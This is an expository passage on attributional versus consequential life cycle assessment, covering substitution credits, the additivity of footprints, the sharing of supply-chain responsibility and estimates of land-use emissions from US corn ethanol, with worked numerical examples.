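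Neither type of model automatically includes every important effect. Ekvall points out that investment in a new energy technology can improve it and so encourage more investment, and that this effect can be very large. Researchers can estimate it roughly by adding experience curves to a model, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it people have already built.

The choice of model can change the result a great deal. Guinée and colleagues cite work by Yang and Heijungs suggesting that differences among consequential models may matter more than the difference between consequential and attributional assessment. "Consequential" therefore refers to a question that researchers try to answer with several quite different methods.

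### Crediting the heat for the electricity it displaces

Suppose demand for heat drives the heat-and-power plant that emits 180 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and its 300 MWh of electricity replace the same amount from another source. Substitution then gives these results for its 500 MWh of heat:

| Emissions of the displaced electricity | Avoided emissions | Charged to the heat | Per MWh of heat |
|---|---|---|---|
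| 0.8 t per MWh | 240 t | −60 t | −120 kg |
| 0.4 t per MWh | 120 t | +60 t | +120 kg |
| 0 t per MWh | 0 t | +180 t | +360 kg |

The displaced source might be an old coal plant, a gas plant, or a wind farm that an investor would otherwise have built. The results in this table vary much more than those from the three allocation keys applied earlier to the same plant, which ranged from 90 to 225 kg per MWh of heat. But all the variation in this table depends on which power source is displaced. That is a question of fact that evidence could help settle, at least in principle, whereas no evidence could show that price is a truer key than energy content.

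District heating adds less to total emissions than a boiler that emits 200 kg per MWh of heat, provided the displaced electricity would have emitted more than about 0.27 tonnes per MWh. An analyst who can't tell whether the right figure for that electricity is 0.4 or 0.8 can therefore still recommend district heating.

The table assumes that heat, the product under study, is the plant's main product and that demand for it drives the plant's operation. This is one of three idealised cases that Ekvall distinguishes. In the second, heat is only a by-product of a plant that runs for its electricity, so extra demand for heat changes nothing at the plant. The analyst then leaves the plant out and considers what would otherwise have happened to the heat. If the operator would have thrown it away, using it causes almost no emissions. If a greenhouse would have used it and must now burn gas, the assessment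 should include that gas. In the third case, the operator can raise heat output while keeping electricity output constant, and the analyst counts only the extra fuel.

Real plants rarely fit one case perfectly, because their owners usually want the income from both products. The analyst's judgement about which product determines the plant's output can therefore matter as much as the figure for displaced electricity. Some researchers would also allow substitution in attributional studies, including Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez in *Substitution modeling can coherently be used in attributional life cycle assessments* (2024), so its use does not prove that a study is consequential.

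### What a comparison of footprints assumes

Wenzel and Weidema base their case largely on the purpose of assessments. Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2013) added a mathematical argument in *Using Attributional Life Cycle Assessment to Estimate Climate Change Mitigation Benefits*, which the Journal of Industrial Ecology printed in early 2014. They disputed a common inference from attributional studies, that if a biofuel's footprint is, say, a third smaller than petrol's, switching to the biofuel will cut emissions by a third.

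The argument starts from what a change in emissions is. Let aᵢ be the amount of some activity in the economy and eᵢ its emissions per unit. Total emissions are the sum of aᵢ × eᵢ over all activities. If a′ᵢ and e′ᵢ are the values with a policy in place, and aᵢ and eᵢ the values without it, then the policy changes emissions by

ΔE = Σ a′ᵢe′ᵢ − Σ aᵢeᵢ

Now treat the whole supply chain of each fuel as one activity, so that e_b is the footprint of a unit of biofuel and e_p that of a unit of petrol. Suppose the policy adds *x* units of biofuel. The two long sums shrink to a comparison of footprints under three assumptions:

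- Total activity in the targeted systems is fixed. Each extra unit of biofuel replaces exactly one unit of petrol, so petrol use falls by *x*.
- No other sector responds. Every other term is then the same in both sums and cancels out.
- Intensities do not depend on scale. The values of e_b and e_p are the same with and without the policy.

What remains is ΔE = *x*(e_b − e_p), the difference between the footprints multiplied by the amount of biofuel.

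Invented numbers show how much can depend on these assumptions. Suppose petrol emits 90 tonnes per terajoule of energy and biofuel 60, and a policy raises biofuel production from 400 to 500 terajoules. Each row after the first drops one assumption and keeps the others:

| What happens | Change in emissions |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | −3,000 t |
| Petrol use falls by only 60 TJ, because cheaper petrol leads people to drive more | +600 t |
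| Farmers elsewhere clear land to replace lost crops, which releases 2,000 t | −1,000 t |
| The extra biofuel comes from poorer land and emits 85 t per TJ | −500 t |

In the last row, biofuel's average footprint rises only from 60 to 65 tonnes per terajoule, but five-sixths of the expected saving disappears.

The assumptions can mislead even when a decision is small. If the policy added one terajoule instead of 100 and people responded in the same proportions, every figure in the table would be a hundredth of its size, but emissions would still rise in the second row.

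The derivation's algebra is hard to dispute. It shows that a difference between footprints need not equal a change in emissions, but it can't show how large the gap is in any real case. Measuring the gap requires estimating how drivers, farmers and other producers respond, and land-use change has proved especially hard to estimate.

The derivation also counts against simple forms of consequential assessment. The table for the heat-and-power plant was calculated as if 300 MWh of new electricity displaces exactly 300 MWh from elsewhere. If the new supply lowers the price and people use more, it might displace only 80 per cent of that. With coal power at 0.8 tonnes per MWh, the credit falls from 240 to 192 tonnes, and the charge to the heat changes from −60 to −12 tonnes. An analyst can follow the five steps correctly and still assume one-for-one displacement, which Plevin and colleagues criticise.

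### The exchange that followed

The article drew several replies. *Is Attributional Life Cycle Assessment Misleading in Policy-Making* (2014), a notice about the exchange from the publisher, Wiley, suggested that the critique applied just as well to areas other than biofuels.

Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang (2014), in *On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA*, objected that Plevin and colleagues had unfairly compared an idealised consequential assessment, which captures every response correctly, with attributional studies as people actually carry them out. Real consequential studies rely on rough models and incomplete data, and they might predict the effects of a policy no better than attributional studies do.

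In *Response to “On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA”* (2014), Plevin and colleagues called this a straw man. They pointed to passages in their original article where they had acknowledged that modelling markets adds substantial uncertainty and that different approaches can give divergent but equally plausible results. The reply answers the charge that they had claimed too much for consequential assessment, but it does less to address the worry about practice. Acknowledging a method's limits doesn't show that real studies using it point in the right direction more often than ordinary attributional ones, and Ekvall thinks they might not.

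Suh and Yang also argued that real studies form a spectrum. An analyst may use average data for electricity, credit a by-product with the production it displaces, and add one market response that seems important. Calling such a study attributional or consequential tells the reader little about it. Some work by Hertwich, who replied in *Understanding the Climate Mitigation Benefits of Product Systems* (2014), doesn't fit neatly under either heading. Guinée and colleagues list his integrated assessments, which combine LCA with scenarios for the whole energy system, as a separate type.

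The spectrum argument is a good reason to distrust the labels, but it does not invalidate the derivation. Readers of any study can check whether it assumes that the new product replaces the old one unit for unit, that other sectors stay the same, and that intensities do not change with scale. Those checks are probably more informative than the name of the method.

Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014) replied in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment*. According to Brander and colleagues' summary, the reply defended attributional assessment for purposes such as product labels and checking whether companies comply with regulations. Plevin and colleagues had already accepted that it could help allocate responsibility for environmental harm, and they stressed that they did not oppose all uses of it. They object to using attributional results to predict what a policy will achieve, which is a narrower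 position than Wenzel's and easier to defend.

Some of the participants have since moved closer together. Miguel Brandão and Annette Cowie, who both signed that reply, later wrote the guide *Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (2024) with Weidema. It describes the consequential method as a robust way to estimate important indirect effects, despite its limitations. Stathatou, Thomas and Realff (2026) argued that assessments of low-carbon systems need to account better for incremental effects to serve policies such as the European Union's carbon border charge.

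### Whether anyone can test the predictions

Dale and Kim (2014) raised a more basic difficulty in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*. A consequential result is the difference between the world with a decision and the world without it, and only one of those worlds exists. After a government introduces a biofuel policy, researchers can measure how much petrol people burn, but not how much they would have burned without the policy.

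Parts of the calculation can be tested, however. In *Prospective consequential life cycle assessment*, Maes, Sacchi and colleagues (2023) adapted Weidema's procedure to the future electricity sector and note that researchers have validated the approach against historical data. This is encouraging but limited, because historical data can show which technologies expanded in a growing market, but it is much harder to show that a particular increase in demand made them expand.

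Without a record of correct and incorrect results, neither school can prove that its figures predict better, which supports the doubts of Guinée and colleagues about the contest. But the derivation shows that attributional figures measure something other than the change a decision causes, which is a reason not to use them as predictions even without such a record.

Plevin and colleagues accept that estimates of consequences may be very uncertain, but argue that the uncertainty is useful to a decision-maker. An option that reduces emissions under every plausible assumption is preferable to one that reduces them only if several guesses turn out well. In the heating example, suppose the displaced electricity could plausibly emit from 0.3 to 0.8 tonnes per MWh. District heating then adds less to total emissions than the boiler across the whole range. If the range is instead 0 to 0.8, the analyst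 can't say which is better, and a decision-maker should know that before spending money, but a single attributional figure would hide it.

This answer works well for someone who can compare options and choose the safer one, but less well when most results are unclear. Ekvall warns that a consequential study that fully accounts for its uncertainty will rarely reach a firm conclusion, and that opponents of a worthwhile environmental measure can use this to cast doubt on the measure. He recommends that analysts describe their results as the consequences they can foresee with their chosen method, rather than as the actual consequences of a decision.

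## Do the results add up to the real total?

A company's departmental accounts have to add up to what the company spent. Defenders of attributional assessment claim the same advantage for its results and call it additivity. Tillman used the word in two senses, which Brander and colleagues separate because consequential assessment can satisfy only one.

In the first sense, results are additive if an analyst can combine two studies, such as one of a waste-water system and one of a detergent. Consequential studies usually allow this. If extra detergent adds 5 tonnes of emissions and extra waste-water treatment adds 8, doing both should add about 13. The sum is wrong if one decision changes the effect of the other, for example if the treatment decision changes the level of demand for treatment that the detergent study assumed. Brander and colleagues expect few such cases. In those cases, the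 analyst can assess the decisions in sequence, starting each study from the situation the previous decision created.

In the second sense, the results for all the world's products must sum to the world's total burden. An attributional model can meet this requirement under certain conditions, but a consequential model generally can't.

### Why a linear model sums

In the imaginary economy with one power process and one fuel process, the attributional results add up to the total emissions. Supplying 1,000 kWh of electricity emits 120 kg of carbon dioxide, including 20 kg from making the 200 litres of fuel that the power plant burns. Suppose households also buy 300 litres of fuel. Making that fuel emits 30 kg, leaving aside what happens when they burn it, so the two results sum to 150 kg. To meet both demands at once, the power plant runs 100 times and emits 100 kg, while the fuel process runs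 five times and emits 50 kg, which also comes to 150 kg.

The figures agree because the model is linear. In the earlier notation, burdens are BA⁻¹f, so if the demand f is split into two parts, the burdens of the parts add up to the burdens of the whole. Schaubroeck and colleagues use apples to show that this fails in a nonlinear model. If the impact were the square of the number of apples, five apples would score 25 and two would score 4, for a sum of 29, but seven apples together would score 49.

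Linearity alone doesn't make the results add up to the real total. Suppose another analyst assesses all 500 litres of fuel that the economy makes and gets 50 kg. Adding this to the electricity's 120 kg gives 170 kg, which is 20 kg too high because both studies count the emissions from the power plant's own fuel. Schaubroeck and colleagues therefore limit the requirement to final products, which people consume directly and which don't enter another product's life cycle. The amounts assessed also can't exceed what the world consumes.

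When a process makes co-products, the footprints also add up only if everyone divides its emissions by the same key. The earlier heat-and-power plant emits 180 tonnes. Heat gets its smallest share when the analyst divides by exergy (45 tonnes), and electricity gets its smallest share when the analyst divides by energy content (67.5 tonnes). If each seller picks the key that favors its own product, the two footprints sum to 112.5 tonnes, and more than a third of the plant's emissions go uncounted.

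When all these conditions hold, the shares add up to the real total by construction. Schaubroeck and colleagues write the total impact as *I* and assign product *i* a fraction *C*ᵢ of it, requiring only that the fractions sum to 1. The shares then sum to *I* even if one product is assigned every emission in the world, so additivity is a weak test of whether a division is sensible.

### Four suppliers in one market

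Brander and colleagues illustrate the consequential problem with a market in which four suppliers start production in a fixed order as demand grows.

| Supplier, in order | Units | Emissions per unit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 kg | 50 kg |
| B | 10 | 7.5 kg | 75 kg |
| C | 15 | 6 kg | 90 kg |
| D | 10 | 10 kg | 100 kg |
| All four | 45 | 7 kg on average | 315 kg |

Supplier D is the marginal supplier, so a consequential study of one unit gives 10 kg. If all the buyers reported that figure for every unit they bought, their reports would sum to 450 kg, which is 43 per cent more than the market emits. No single report would contain an arithmetic error, and D would make one unit fewer if any one buyer gave up a unit. But D makes only ten units, so the 10 kg figure cannot apply to all 45 units at once.

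Charging whole buyers instead of single units doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one buyer takes 10 units and another takes 35, and suppliers shut down in reverse order when demand falls. If the small buyer leaves, D closes and emissions fall by 100 kg. If the large buyer leaves instead, only A keeps producing, and emissions fall by 265 kg. The two savings add up to 365 kg, but this sum counts D's emissions twice and omits A's.

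| Method | Buyer of 10 | Buyer of 35 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate of 7 kg | 70 kg | 245 kg | 315 kg |
| Marginal rate of 10 kg | 100 kg | 350 kg | 450 kg |
| Remove each buyer alone | 100 kg | 265 kg | 365 kg |
| Remove the small buyer, then the large one | 100 kg | 215 kg | 315 kg |
| Remove the large buyer, then the small one | 50 kg | 265 kg | 315 kg |

Removing the buyers one at a time always gives the right total, because emissions start at 315 kg and end at zero. But each buyer's figure depends on the order of removal, and nothing in the market determines which order is correct. The small buyer is charged 100 kg if it leaves first and 50 kg if it leaves second, though it buys the same ten units in both cases.

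An analyst could average over the two orders, which gives 75 and 240 kg. Game theorists call the general version of this method the Shapley value. It treats the buyers evenly and its shares add up to the total, but ten buyers can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. It is also a rule for dividing a total. Emissions wouldn't fall by 75 kg in either order if the small buyer left, so an analyst who uses this method has gone back to attributional assessment with a more complicated allocation key.

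Substitution creates a separate gap between the results and the real total. With a credit for avoided coal power, the heat from the 180-tonne plant came to minus 60 tonnes. If a second analyst assesses the electricity and gives it a credit for replacing 500 MWh of boiler heat, at 200 kg per MWh, the electricity comes to 80 tonnes. The two results add up to 20 tonnes, but the plant emits 180.

### When marginal charges do add up

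The general condition comes from a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler. Let *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on be the amounts that different parties buy, and let *f* be the total burden that results. Charge each party its amount multiplied by the slope of the total with respect to that amount. These charges sum to the total,

Σ *u*ᵢ × ∂*f*/∂*u*ᵢ = *f*,

at every level of purchases if and only if *f* is homogeneous of degree 1. This means that when everyone's purchases grow by some factor, the total burden grows by the same factor. (The theorem also needs *f* to be smooth.)

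The four-supplier market fails the condition. When demand doubles from 10 to 20 units, emissions rise from 50 to 125 kg. The error can also go either way within this one market:

- With demand at 20 units, charging everyone at the rate of the last unit gives 150 kg, which is 25 too many.
- With demand at 35 units, the last unit comes from the fairly clean supplier C. The charges sum to 210 kg, and the market emits 215.
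- With demand at 45 units, the charges are 135 kg too high.

Marginal charges add up to more than the real total when the last unit is dirtier than the average, and to less when it is cleaner. A grid might deliver 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, mostly from coal, with average emissions of 700 grams per kilowatt-hour, while investors meet every change in demand with wind farms that emit nothing. Marginal charges would then sum to zero, although the grid emitted 70,000 tonnes a year.

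Equipment that comes in large units can also keep the charges from adding up to the real total, but using expected values mostly fixes this, as it did for a household's share of a new power plant. Schaubroeck and colleagues imagine a machine that can wash 1,000 apples, so the 1,001st apple requires a second machine. With exactly 1,001 apples, removing any one would make a machine unnecessary. If every apple is charged for the machine it could save, the charges sum to 1,001 machines, though only two exist. With 1,002 apples, removing any one saves nothing, so the charges sum to zero. If nobody knows the exact number of apples, however, each is charged for about a thousandth of a machine, and 2,000 apples are charged for about two machines. A lasting difference between average and marginal burdens, as with coal plants and wind farms, causes a mismatch that is harder to fix.

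Bankers face the same problem when they divide a portfolio's risk among its parts. Tasche's *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) sets out when slope-based charges work for them. Suppose two unrelated investments have losses with standard deviations of 3 and 4 million euros. Together they have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 million rather than 7 million, because bad years for one are often ordinary years for the other. This measure of risk is homogeneous of degree 1, so Euler's condition holds. The slopes are 3/5 and 4/5, so the charges are 3 × 3/5 = 1.8 million and 4 × 4/5 = 3.2 million, which sum to 5 million.

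Removing only the first investment reduces the risk from 5 million to 4 million, and removing only the second reduces it from 5 million to 3 million. Charges based on these reductions total 3 million, which leaves 2 million of risk that nobody is charged for. Tasche shows that such with-and-without charges can't sum to more than the total when the risk measure is smooth, homogeneous of degree 1, and never treats a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts. But in the market with four suppliers, they summed to more than the total. So a regulator who charges each party for the difference it makes can't know in advance whether the charges will exceed the total or fall short of it without knowing how the parties' contributions interact.

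An obvious remedy is to rescale the charges until they sum correctly. Tasche notes that banks' with-and-without charges are sometimes defined this way, and that this has a drawback. A bank can use an unscaled slope to judge whether expanding a business slightly would improve the return on the capital it holds against risk, but it generally can't use a rescaled with-and-without charge for this. Rescaling the two buyers' charges causes a similar problem. Scaling 100 and 265 kg down to fit gives about 86 and 229 kg, which sum to 315 kg, but emissions still fall by 100 kg if the small buyer leaves. Scaling the uniform marginal rate of 10 kg down to fit gives 7 kg, which is the average.

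### How much the choice matters for warming

The size of the problem depends on the case, and for global warming it is mild. During the negotiations over the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, Brazil proposed setting developed nations' reduction targets in proportion to their responsibility for warming. Enting, in *Automatic differentiation in the analysis of strategies for mitigation of global change*, explains why this division of responsibility is ambiguous. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat at particular wavelengths, and as these become partly saturated, an extra tonne has less effect than earlier tonnes had, so the marginal effect is below the average effect.

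One method calculates the slope of warming with respect to each nation's emissions, then rescales the results so they add up to the total. Another runs a climate model repeatedly, with all emissions stopping in 1960, then in 1980 and so on, and assigns the difference between successive runs to the emissions of the intervening years. This second method also removes emissions in sequence, but here the dates determine the order, whereas the market for 45 units had no given order.

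Trudinger and Enting (2005), in *Comparison of formalisms for attributing responsibility for climate change*, tested seven methods and preferred these two. In their examples, the methods typically differed by up to a few per cent, with the largest gaps for regions whose emissions had changed unusually over time. Other choices, such as which model to use and which gases to count, produced a range about five times as wide for warming in the year 2000, so the choice of method was one of the smaller uncertainties.

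### The 100 per cent rule and its critics

Finnveden and colleagues reject the requirement that all attributional results sum to the world's total, which they call "the 100 % rule". In their main example, a study of diesel fuel includes making and burning it, a study of a truck includes the diesel the truck burns, and a study of a waste-collection service that uses the truck includes the same diesel again. Adding up assessments of every product in the world would therefore give a sum far larger than the world's emissions. They also note that a refinery makes 10 to 15 products besides diesel, and that the sum can rise or fall when analysts use different methods to divide the refinery's environmental burdens among them all.

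Finnveden and colleagues accept that the rule could hold in special cases, such as when a company assesses everything it sells under its own fixed rules, or when a set of final products is assessed under common rules for system boundaries, allocation and long-lived goods. But they expect final products to be hard to identify, and they note that most published studies assess things other than final products.

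Schaubroeck (2023), in *Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment for society*, replied that the UNEP/SETAC definition had limited the rule to final products from the start. The definition describes what would happen in theory if analysts assessed all of them. In practice no analyst does, but no analyst traces every process in a life cycle either, and nobody abandons the idea of a life cycle for that reason. If a product is sometimes final and sometimes not, an analyst can divide it into final and non-final shares. An analyst can even legitimately add the footprint of a pleasure drive to that of some petrol, as long as the drive did not use that petrol.

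Schaubroeck is right about the definition, but the criticism still stands for anyone who wants to use the numbers. A reader can't add up footprints from the literature, because the studies cover overlapping products and use different allocation keys. Attributional results add up only if someone draws up a list of products, fixes one key for each shared process and makes everyone follow both. Departmental accounts likewise add up because the finance office makes every department follow the same rules.

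Footprints are also hard to reconcile with annual totals because they cover a product's whole life. Suppose building a car emits 6 tonnes and driving it emits 2 tonnes a year for 15 years. The car's footprint is 36 tonnes, but in its first year it adds only 8 tonnes to the national inventory. The footprints of all the cars sold in a year will match that year's emissions from building and driving cars only if sales and technology have been constant for a long time. Weidema and his co-workers therefore objected that the 100 per cent rule assumes an unrealistic steady state. Schaubroeck and colleagues answer that analysts can also add up burdens spread over many years. That works if the total covers the same years, but no official inventory reports such a total.

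The results can also fail to add up at the last step of an assessment, which converts emissions into effects. Smog forms from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds together. Suppose, as a great simplification, that the amount of smog were the product of the two, so that 3 units of one and 4 of the other made 12 units of smog. Multiplying the amount of each pollutant by the smog that one more unit of it would add would assign 12 units to the nitrogen oxides and another 12 to the organic compounds, twice the real total. Schaubroeck and colleagues argue that a truly attributional method would have to partition the smog between the pollutants, as it partitions a power plant's emissions, and that current methods don't. Schaubroeck concludes from this that only consequential assessment can currently be carried out consistently. That seems too sweeping, since a carbon footprint weights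 each kilogram of gas by a fixed factor and so does add up, but the complaint is fair for assessments that cover smog.

### Counting one emission at every link

Diesel is counted in several studies because products contain other products, and companies in a supply chain can likewise count the same emissions more than once. *Sharing responsibility along the supply chain* (2024), an information sheet from the Centre for Integrated Sustainability Analysis at the University of Sydney, proposes to fix this by having each firm keep half of its own emissions and half of those it received from its suppliers, and pass the rest on to its customers. The table applies this method to an invented supply chain.

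| Party | Own emissions | Full upstream footprint | Share under the 50:50 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 80 t | 80 t | 40 t |
| Steelworks | 40 t | 120 t | 40 t |
| Car factory | 20 t | 140 t | 30 t |
| Car buyers | – | – | 30 t |
| Sum | 140 t | 340 t | 140 t |

Under this rule the shares add up to the total again, but their sizes depend on where one company ends and the next begins. If the mine and the steelworks merge, they keep 60 of their combined 120 tonnes, down from 80. The car factory's share and the buyers' share each rise to 40 tonnes, although the steelmaking hasn't changed. A charge based on this rule with a fixed 50 per cent split would reward mergers.

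A simpler solution is to add up only each company's direct emissions, which the Greenhouse Gas Protocol calls scope 1. Several companies can still report the same tonne for other purposes. For example, a power station's direct emissions also appear in its customers' reports as emissions from purchased electricity, but a regulator who wants the total leaves out the customers' entries. Brander and colleagues give this answer to Weidema's view that responsibility, unlike mass, is not conserved.

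Consistent rules matter for electricity too. *Electricity accounting in life cycle assessment* (Holzapfel, Bach and Finkbeiner, 2023) describes two ways of assigning emissions to electricity users. One gives every user in a region the regional average. The other lets users claim renewable power by buying certificates and gives everyone else the average for the remaining power. Either method avoids double counting if everyone uses it. If companies use different methods, the same hydropower can lower the footprints of both a certificate holder and a customer who reports the regional average. The two methods can also give very different results. In the data the paper cites, Norway's power stations emitted about 4 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but the figure for Norwegian users without certificates was 405 grams.

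### Fixed budgets and single decisions

Additivity matters most to someone who has to keep a total below a limit. Brander and colleagues argue that sustainability is a property of a whole system, since companies can each be efficient and together still exceed what the climate tolerates. They cite the Science Based Targets initiative, which helps companies set climate goals. One of its methods estimates each sector's future output and its share of a global carbon budget, then uses both to set the emissions each company may cause per unit of output. The budget in their example is 550 to 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050, for a warming limit of 2°C. If every company meets its target, total emissions should stay within the budget, provided that production doesn't exceed the forecast.

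Any fixed budget, whether for carbon or for the total risk from AI systems, needs charges that sum to the quantity it limits. Suppose a regulator allows the market with four suppliers to emit 315 kg and charges every unit at the marginal rate of 10 kg. The budget would appear to be exhausted after 31 units, although all 45 fit within it. Overcounting like this is wasteful, but undercounting is worse. On the coal-heavy grid where wind farms meet every change in demand, the charges are zero, so the budget would never appear to shrink.

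Charges can sum to the real total and still mislead buyers. Suppose the small buyer signs a contract with supplier A, the cleanest of the four, and the rules let it report A's emissions. Its charge falls from 70 to 50 kg. The large buyer must then report everything else, so its charge rises from 245 to 265 kg. The accounts still sum to 315 kg, and emissions haven't changed. Brander and colleagues quote two conditions that Rodrigues and co-workers proposed in 2006 for any measure of environmental responsibility. The shares must sum to the total, and a party's share may fall only if total burdens fall. The contract with supplier A meets only the first.

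Weidema and his co-workers consider the two conditions mutually exclusive within one method, since one describes a fixed state and the other a change. That generally seems right, except when burdens are strictly proportional to output and nobody else reacts to a party's choice. Average and marginal figures are then equal and one number can meet both conditions, but few real markets come close to this.

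Someone facing a single decision can ignore the world total. If the small buyer wants to know what leaving the market would achieve, the answer is 100 kg, even if similar answers for everyone else would add up to more than the real total. Each answer describes a separate alternative in which the other buyers stay.

The sum matters again when several of these alternatives happen together. A minister who persuades both buyers to leave and adds up their separate estimates will announce a saving of 365 kg in a market that emits only 315. This is a failure of additivity in Tillman's first sense, and it grows with the size of the measures. If ten buyers each give up one unit, their separate savings of 10 kg add up correctly to 100 kg, because supplier D made all ten units. A government with a long list of large measures has to assess them together, or recalculate after each one and accept that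 a measure's saving depends on its place in the list.

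## What biofuels show about predicting market responses

A national mandate to blend biofuel into petrol is large enough to affect world markets. Most early life-cycle studies of American corn ethanol ignored those market effects. They followed the fuel from the field to the exhaust pipe and found modestly lower greenhouse-gas emissions than for petrol. This left out indirect land-use change, the conversion of land elsewhere because crops or cropland went to a new use. If a distillery buys corn that would have fed cattle, for example, a farmer somewhere may clear grassland or forest to grow replacement feed.

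Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, argued that the omission made the accounts one-sided. Standard figures at the time put emissions from petrol at 92 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of energy, and those from growing, refining and burning corn ethanol at 135. Analysts then subtracted 62 grams for the carbon dioxide that the corn absorbs as it grows, which left ethanol at 74 after rounding, a fifth below petrol. But this credit ignored the food or carbon storage that the land had provided before it was used for fuel.

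Researchers have since estimated the missing term for corn ethanol many times, with different models and data, so their estimates give a good idea of how well anyone can predict a market's response.

### From a litre of ethanol to a cleared hectare

Searchinger and colleagues used a worldwide agricultural model to project what would happen if American ethanol production in 2016 were 56 billion litres higher than expected. Each of the calculation's six steps depends on a disputable assumption.

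1. Ethanol takes corn. The extra fuel would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Distilling leaves a grain residue that replaces about a third of the lost animal feed, so this step depends on which feeds the residue displaces.

2. Prices rise. Corn goes up by 40 per cent, soybeans by 20 and wheat by 17, because farmers switch soybean and wheat fields to corn. The less that growers and buyers respond to prices, the further prices have to rise.

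3. People consume less. The elasticity of demand governs this step, and the one that matters is for food and feed as a whole. It is lower than the elasticity for any single grain, since a buyer can replace corn with wheat but can't easily replace food. World meat consumption falls by 0.9 per cent and dairy by 0.6.

4. Yields may rise. Higher prices encourage farmers to irrigate and fertilise more, but also to rotate crops less and to plant poorer land. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that these effects cancel out, which amounts to setting the yield elasticity at zero.

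5. Farmers plant new cropland. This step depends on how strongly planted area responds to price, and on how productive the new land is. American corn exports fall by 62 per cent, and the countries that replace them generally need more land per tonne. The model projected 10.8 million new hectares, including 2.8 million in Brazil, 2.3 million in China and India, and 2.2 million in the United States.

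6. The land releases carbon. The amount depends on what grew there before. Searchinger and colleagues assumed that farmers in each region would clear forest, savannah and grassland in the same proportions as in the 1990s, and that clearing releases all the carbon in the plants and a quarter of the carbon in the soil. They also counted the carbon that growing forests would have gone on absorbing. The average came to 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare.

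Multiplying 10.8 million hectares by 351 tonnes per hectare gives about 3.8 billion tonnes. Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, that is roughly 105 grams per megajoule, close to the published figure of 104. Adding 104 to ethanol's 74 gives 177 after rounding, nearly twice the figure for petrol. A hectare of corn ethanol saves only 1.8 tonnes a year when land-use change is left out, so the fuel would take 167 years to offset the carbon released by clearing land.

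Steps 3, 4 and 5 trade off against one another, because grain that people stop consuming, or that existing fields supply, does not need new land. The earlier formula for a market's response applies here, with the producers' side split into land and yield. The share of the missing grain that comes from new land is *a*/(*a* + *y* + *d*), where *a*, *y* and *d* are the elasticities of planted area, yields and demand.

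An example with invented numbers shows how sensitive the result is. Suppose ethanol production uses the corn from 10 million hectares, the residue replaces a third of that corn, and new land yields three-quarters as much as old land.

| *a* | *y* | *d* | Missing grain grown on new land | New cropland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 80% | 7.1 million ha |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 40% | 3.6 million ha |

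In the second row, a 10 per cent rise in the price of corn would raise yields by only 1.5 per cent. An effect that small is hard to distinguish from the effect of good summer weather, but here it helps to halve the amount of land that farmers clear.

A small footprint isn't always good, either. If *d* is high, the footprint is small because people eat less. Searchinger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in consumption to poorer diets in developing countries, and say the resulting greenhouse-gas benefit is probably not desirable.

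### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main estimates of land-use emissions from American corn ethanol, in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule. Every estimate with a stated period spreads the emissions over 30 years.

| Estimate | Design | In the US | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | World agricultural model, projection for 2016 | – | – | 104 |
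| California's regulator, 2009 | Economic model | – | – | 30 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | Economic model with market responses and by-products | – | – | 27 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 2010 | Regulatory projection for 2022 | −3.8 | 30.1 | 26.3 |
| California's regulator, value approved for 2019 | Economic model | – | – | 19.8 |
| GREET, 2020 defaults | Argonne National Laboratory's life-cycle model | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 |
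| Lark and colleagues, 2022 | Statistical estimate from US data, 2008–2016 | 38.7 | not estimated | – |

*Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use* (Hertel, Golub, Plevin and colleagues, 2010) cut the first emissions estimate to about a quarter. It found that by-products and market responses reduce the new cropland to 28 hectares for every 100 hectares of corn grown for ethanol. The 2008 projection was 84 hectares per 100, even with the by-product included. This threefold difference in land explains most of the fourfold difference in emissions, and the rest presumably comes from the carbon per hectare.

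Even so, 27 grams was enough to cancel ethanol's advantage at the time. In the figures Searchinger and colleagues started from, ethanol emitted only 18 grams less than petrol, excluding land use. Later models estimate much lower emissions for the rest of ethanol's life cycle. Without the land-use term, the EPA's projection for 2022 and GREET's 2020 defaults put ethanol at about 46 or 47 grams, against 93 for petrol. Adding 27 grams would still leave ethanol well below petrol.

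GREET's very low total depends partly on cropland-pasture, land that alternates between crops and grazing and is the model's largest source of new cropland. In their reply to critics, discussed below, Lark and colleagues point out that in GREET, soil gains carbon when farmers plough this land, which contradicts nearly all field observations. Other databases assume that converting it releases half the emissions of converting ordinary grassland.

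The 30-year period is a different kind of assumption because it depends on what to value, and no evidence about markets or soils could show that it is right. Most of the carbon escapes soon after clearing, while ethanol production continues for as long as the distilleries run, so the 2008 estimate would be 156 grams over 20 years and 31 over 100. Searchinger and colleagues reasonably chose 30 years, partly because cuts in that period matter most for avoiding irreversible damage, and partly because people usually see ethanol as a bridge to better technologies.

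### A dispute over American grassland

Congress passed the Renewable Fuel Standard, the American biofuel mandate, in 2005 and greatly expanded it in 2007. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) used years of price and land records to estimate what the expansion had done, rather than project what it would do.

They compared the actual world with one in which only the 2005 version applied, a difference of 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year. Using a statistical model of crop prices, they attributed a 31 per cent rise in the price of corn to the expansion. They then used past data on how farmers respond to prices to estimate that farmers converted an extra 1.8 million hectares to crops and retired 0.4 million fewer hectares from farming, a net increase in cropland of about 2.1 million hectares. The lost carbon came to 29.7 grams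 per megajoule, and nitrous oxide from the extra fertiliser brought the total to 38.7.

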